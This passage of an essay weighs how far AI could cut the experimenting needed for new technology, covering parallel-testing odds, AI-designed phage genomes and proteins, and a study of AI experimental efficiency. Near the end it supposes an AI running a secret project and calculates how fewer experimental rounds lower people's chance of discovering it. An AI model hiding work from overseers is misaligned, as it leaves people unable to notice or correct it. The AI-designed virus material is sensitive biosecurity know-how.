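Yudkowsky and Soares reply that intelligence can also shorten the time spent on testing. A clever designer may find the answer in existing data, invent a faster test or run many tests at once. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, explained a known irregularity in Mercury's orbit before anyone tested the theory during the 1919 eclipse. A designer can also build something that works whichever theory is right, as engineers did when they gave GPS satellites one clock that used Einstein's theory and another that did not.

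These methods have limits. Astronomers had to measure Mercury's orbit before Einstein could explain it. A designer can allow for several possible answers only after thinking of them, and Castle Bravo's designers had not thought of the reaction that increased its yield.

### Many candidates at once

Parallel testing has the most evidence behind it. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − h)^n, where h is the hit rate and n is the number of candidates, the same formula as for Drexler's alternative designs. With a hit rate of 5%, a single candidate has a 95% chance of failing, but 50 candidates give a 92% chance of at least one success, and 100 give 99.4%. Testing 100 candidates together may take no longer than testing one, so a designer can succeed in the first round even with a low hit rate. That round is still 100 tries, and the designer must be able to make all the candidates, survive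 about 95 failures and recognise the successes.

In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), with a natural virus called ΦX174 as a template. According to Stanford University (2026), DNA is expensive to make, so King wrote software to pick the most promising of several thousand candidates. The scientific information service CAS reports that the researchers made nearly 300 of the genomes and 16 produced working viruses, a success rate of about 5%.

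Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* notes that a single mutation is often enough to disable a genome, so this result was remarkable. Some of the new viruses infected bacteria at least as well as ΦX174, and a mixture of them killed bacteria that had evolved resistance to ΦX174.

Longer genomes would be much harder to design. If errors strike each letter of DNA independently, doubling the length squares the hit rate, so 5% becomes 1 in 400. A genome ten times as long would work about once in 10 trillion attempts. Better models would make fewer errors, but CAS also predicts that the number of designs researchers must build will rise far faster than the cost of computing. King told Kavanagh (2025) that designing a whole living organism would require many experimental advances. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) found no published case in which AI had designed a new human pathogen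 and experiments had confirmed that it worked.

Hit rates for proteins are higher. *Generative artificial intelligence for de novo protein design* (2023) reports two early successes with language models. Designing a protein that binds to a chosen target, as many drugs must, is harder. In 2023 Joseph Watson and colleagues succeeded with 19% of their designs, roughly a hundred times the rate of earlier methods. Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported an average success rate of about 46% in 2025. For antibodies, computational methods had typically succeeded less than 0.1% of the time before the company Chai Discovery reached about 16% in 2025.

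| Designs | What counted as success | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| General proteins | Dissolved without clumping | 152 of 228 (67%) |
| Lysozymes, a type of enzyme | Worked as enzymes | 66 of 90 (73%) |
| Binding proteins, 2023 | Bound to the target | 19% |
| Binding proteins, 2025 | Bound to the target | About 46% |
| Antibodies, 2025 | Bound to the target | About 16% |
| Virus genomes, 2025 | Produced a working virus | 16 of nearly 300 (5%) |

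The rates measure different things, and researchers chose different targets, so the table can't show a single trend. Binding to a target is also only a first step towards a useful drug.

The antibody results show how the formula can mislead. Chai Discovery tested up to 20 designs against each of 52 targets. If each design had independently had a 16% chance of success, about 97% of targets tested with 20 designs (1 − 0.84^20) would have had at least one success, but only half of all 52 targets did. Designs for a difficult target tended to fail together, as alternative designs do when they share a flaw.

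Parallel testing also helps less when a machine needs several new parts that can't be tested separately. Suppose it needs five, and each candidate design for a part has a 5% chance of working. A designer who can test 100 candidates for each part has about a 97% chance (0.994^5) of finding a working version of all five. If the parts can only be tested together, about one complete machine in 3.2 million works (0.05^5), and 10,000 machines built in parallel have a 0.3% chance of including one that works. On these numbers, the essayist's doubts about 10,000 attempts are reasonable. But if an AI could raise each untested part's chance of working to 80%, about a third of the complete machines would work, and ten attempts would give a 98% chance of at least one success. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how well an AI could predict the behaviour of parts that nobody has measured.

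A few more complicated devices have worked the first time. In June 2024 a small rocket engine designed by software from the Dubai company LEAP 71 worked on its first firing, but the software used rules that people had written. In 2023 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that an AI program had generated the logic for a processor in under five hours. The manufactured chip ran the Linux operating system about as fast as an Intel processor from 1991. Both designs relied on materials and components that engineers already understood well. Nobody has counted the AI designs that failed, so we can't calculate a success rate from these cases.

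### Fewer experiments for the same result

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently AI models experiment, using eight AI research tasks such as choosing training data. Each model designed its experiments and interpreted the results, while another AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. They also recruited 24 human experts to do the same work, and compared the models with the best expert attempt at each task.

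Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to match a result that took an expert 40. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months.

Models can partly replace experiments with predictions. Jaffe and Sherburn asked several models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The models closed about half of the gap in accuracy between guessing that the last score would repeat and the estimated limit set by random variation. In another test, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It became 1.38 times as efficient, but the uncertainty range of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no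 improvement.

The models still reasoned carelessly in some ways. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in the 540 model submissions they classified, but they found none in the experts' submissions either.

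These tasks suited AI because the models could get a clear score quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The study also did not test whether models choose worthwhile problems. Anthropic tests this separately by having models judge which of two research proposals experts would prefer. Researchers agree with the test's answers only about 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 scored 60% at best, compared with 50% for guessing.

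### Counting the rounds

AI systems such as AlphaFold have already replaced some calculations that required too much computing power, and AI has reduced the number of experiments needed for some research. Human failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an AI's designs will work. But nobody has yet shown that an AI can design a new kind of physical machine without measurements of its parts, so an AI designer would still need them.

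A forecaster could estimate how many rounds of experiment a project needs and how long each round takes. Suppose people would need 30 rounds of one month each. An AI that needed 2.3 times fewer rounds would finish in about 13 months, however fast it thought between rounds. Jaffe and Sherburn's figure of 2.3 comes from software, so it may not apply to laboratory work. An AI might also find ways to shorten each round.

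The number of rounds also matters for safety, because each round gives people a chance to notice what an AI is doing. If they had an independent 5% chance of discovering a secret project in each round, their overall chance of discovering it would be 79% over 30 rounds, 49% over 13, and 5% over one.

Denain and Ho (2026) write in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay published by Epoch AI, that hardly anyone has made such estimates for specific technologies. They suggest working out a plausible route to a technology, then stating how many AIs there are, how fast they work and what equipment they can use. They cite one example, by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system and found that abundant robot labour could double it within weeks. Until someone does the same for nanotechnology, predictions of a few days and of 30 years both rest on guesses about how much experimenting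 it would take.
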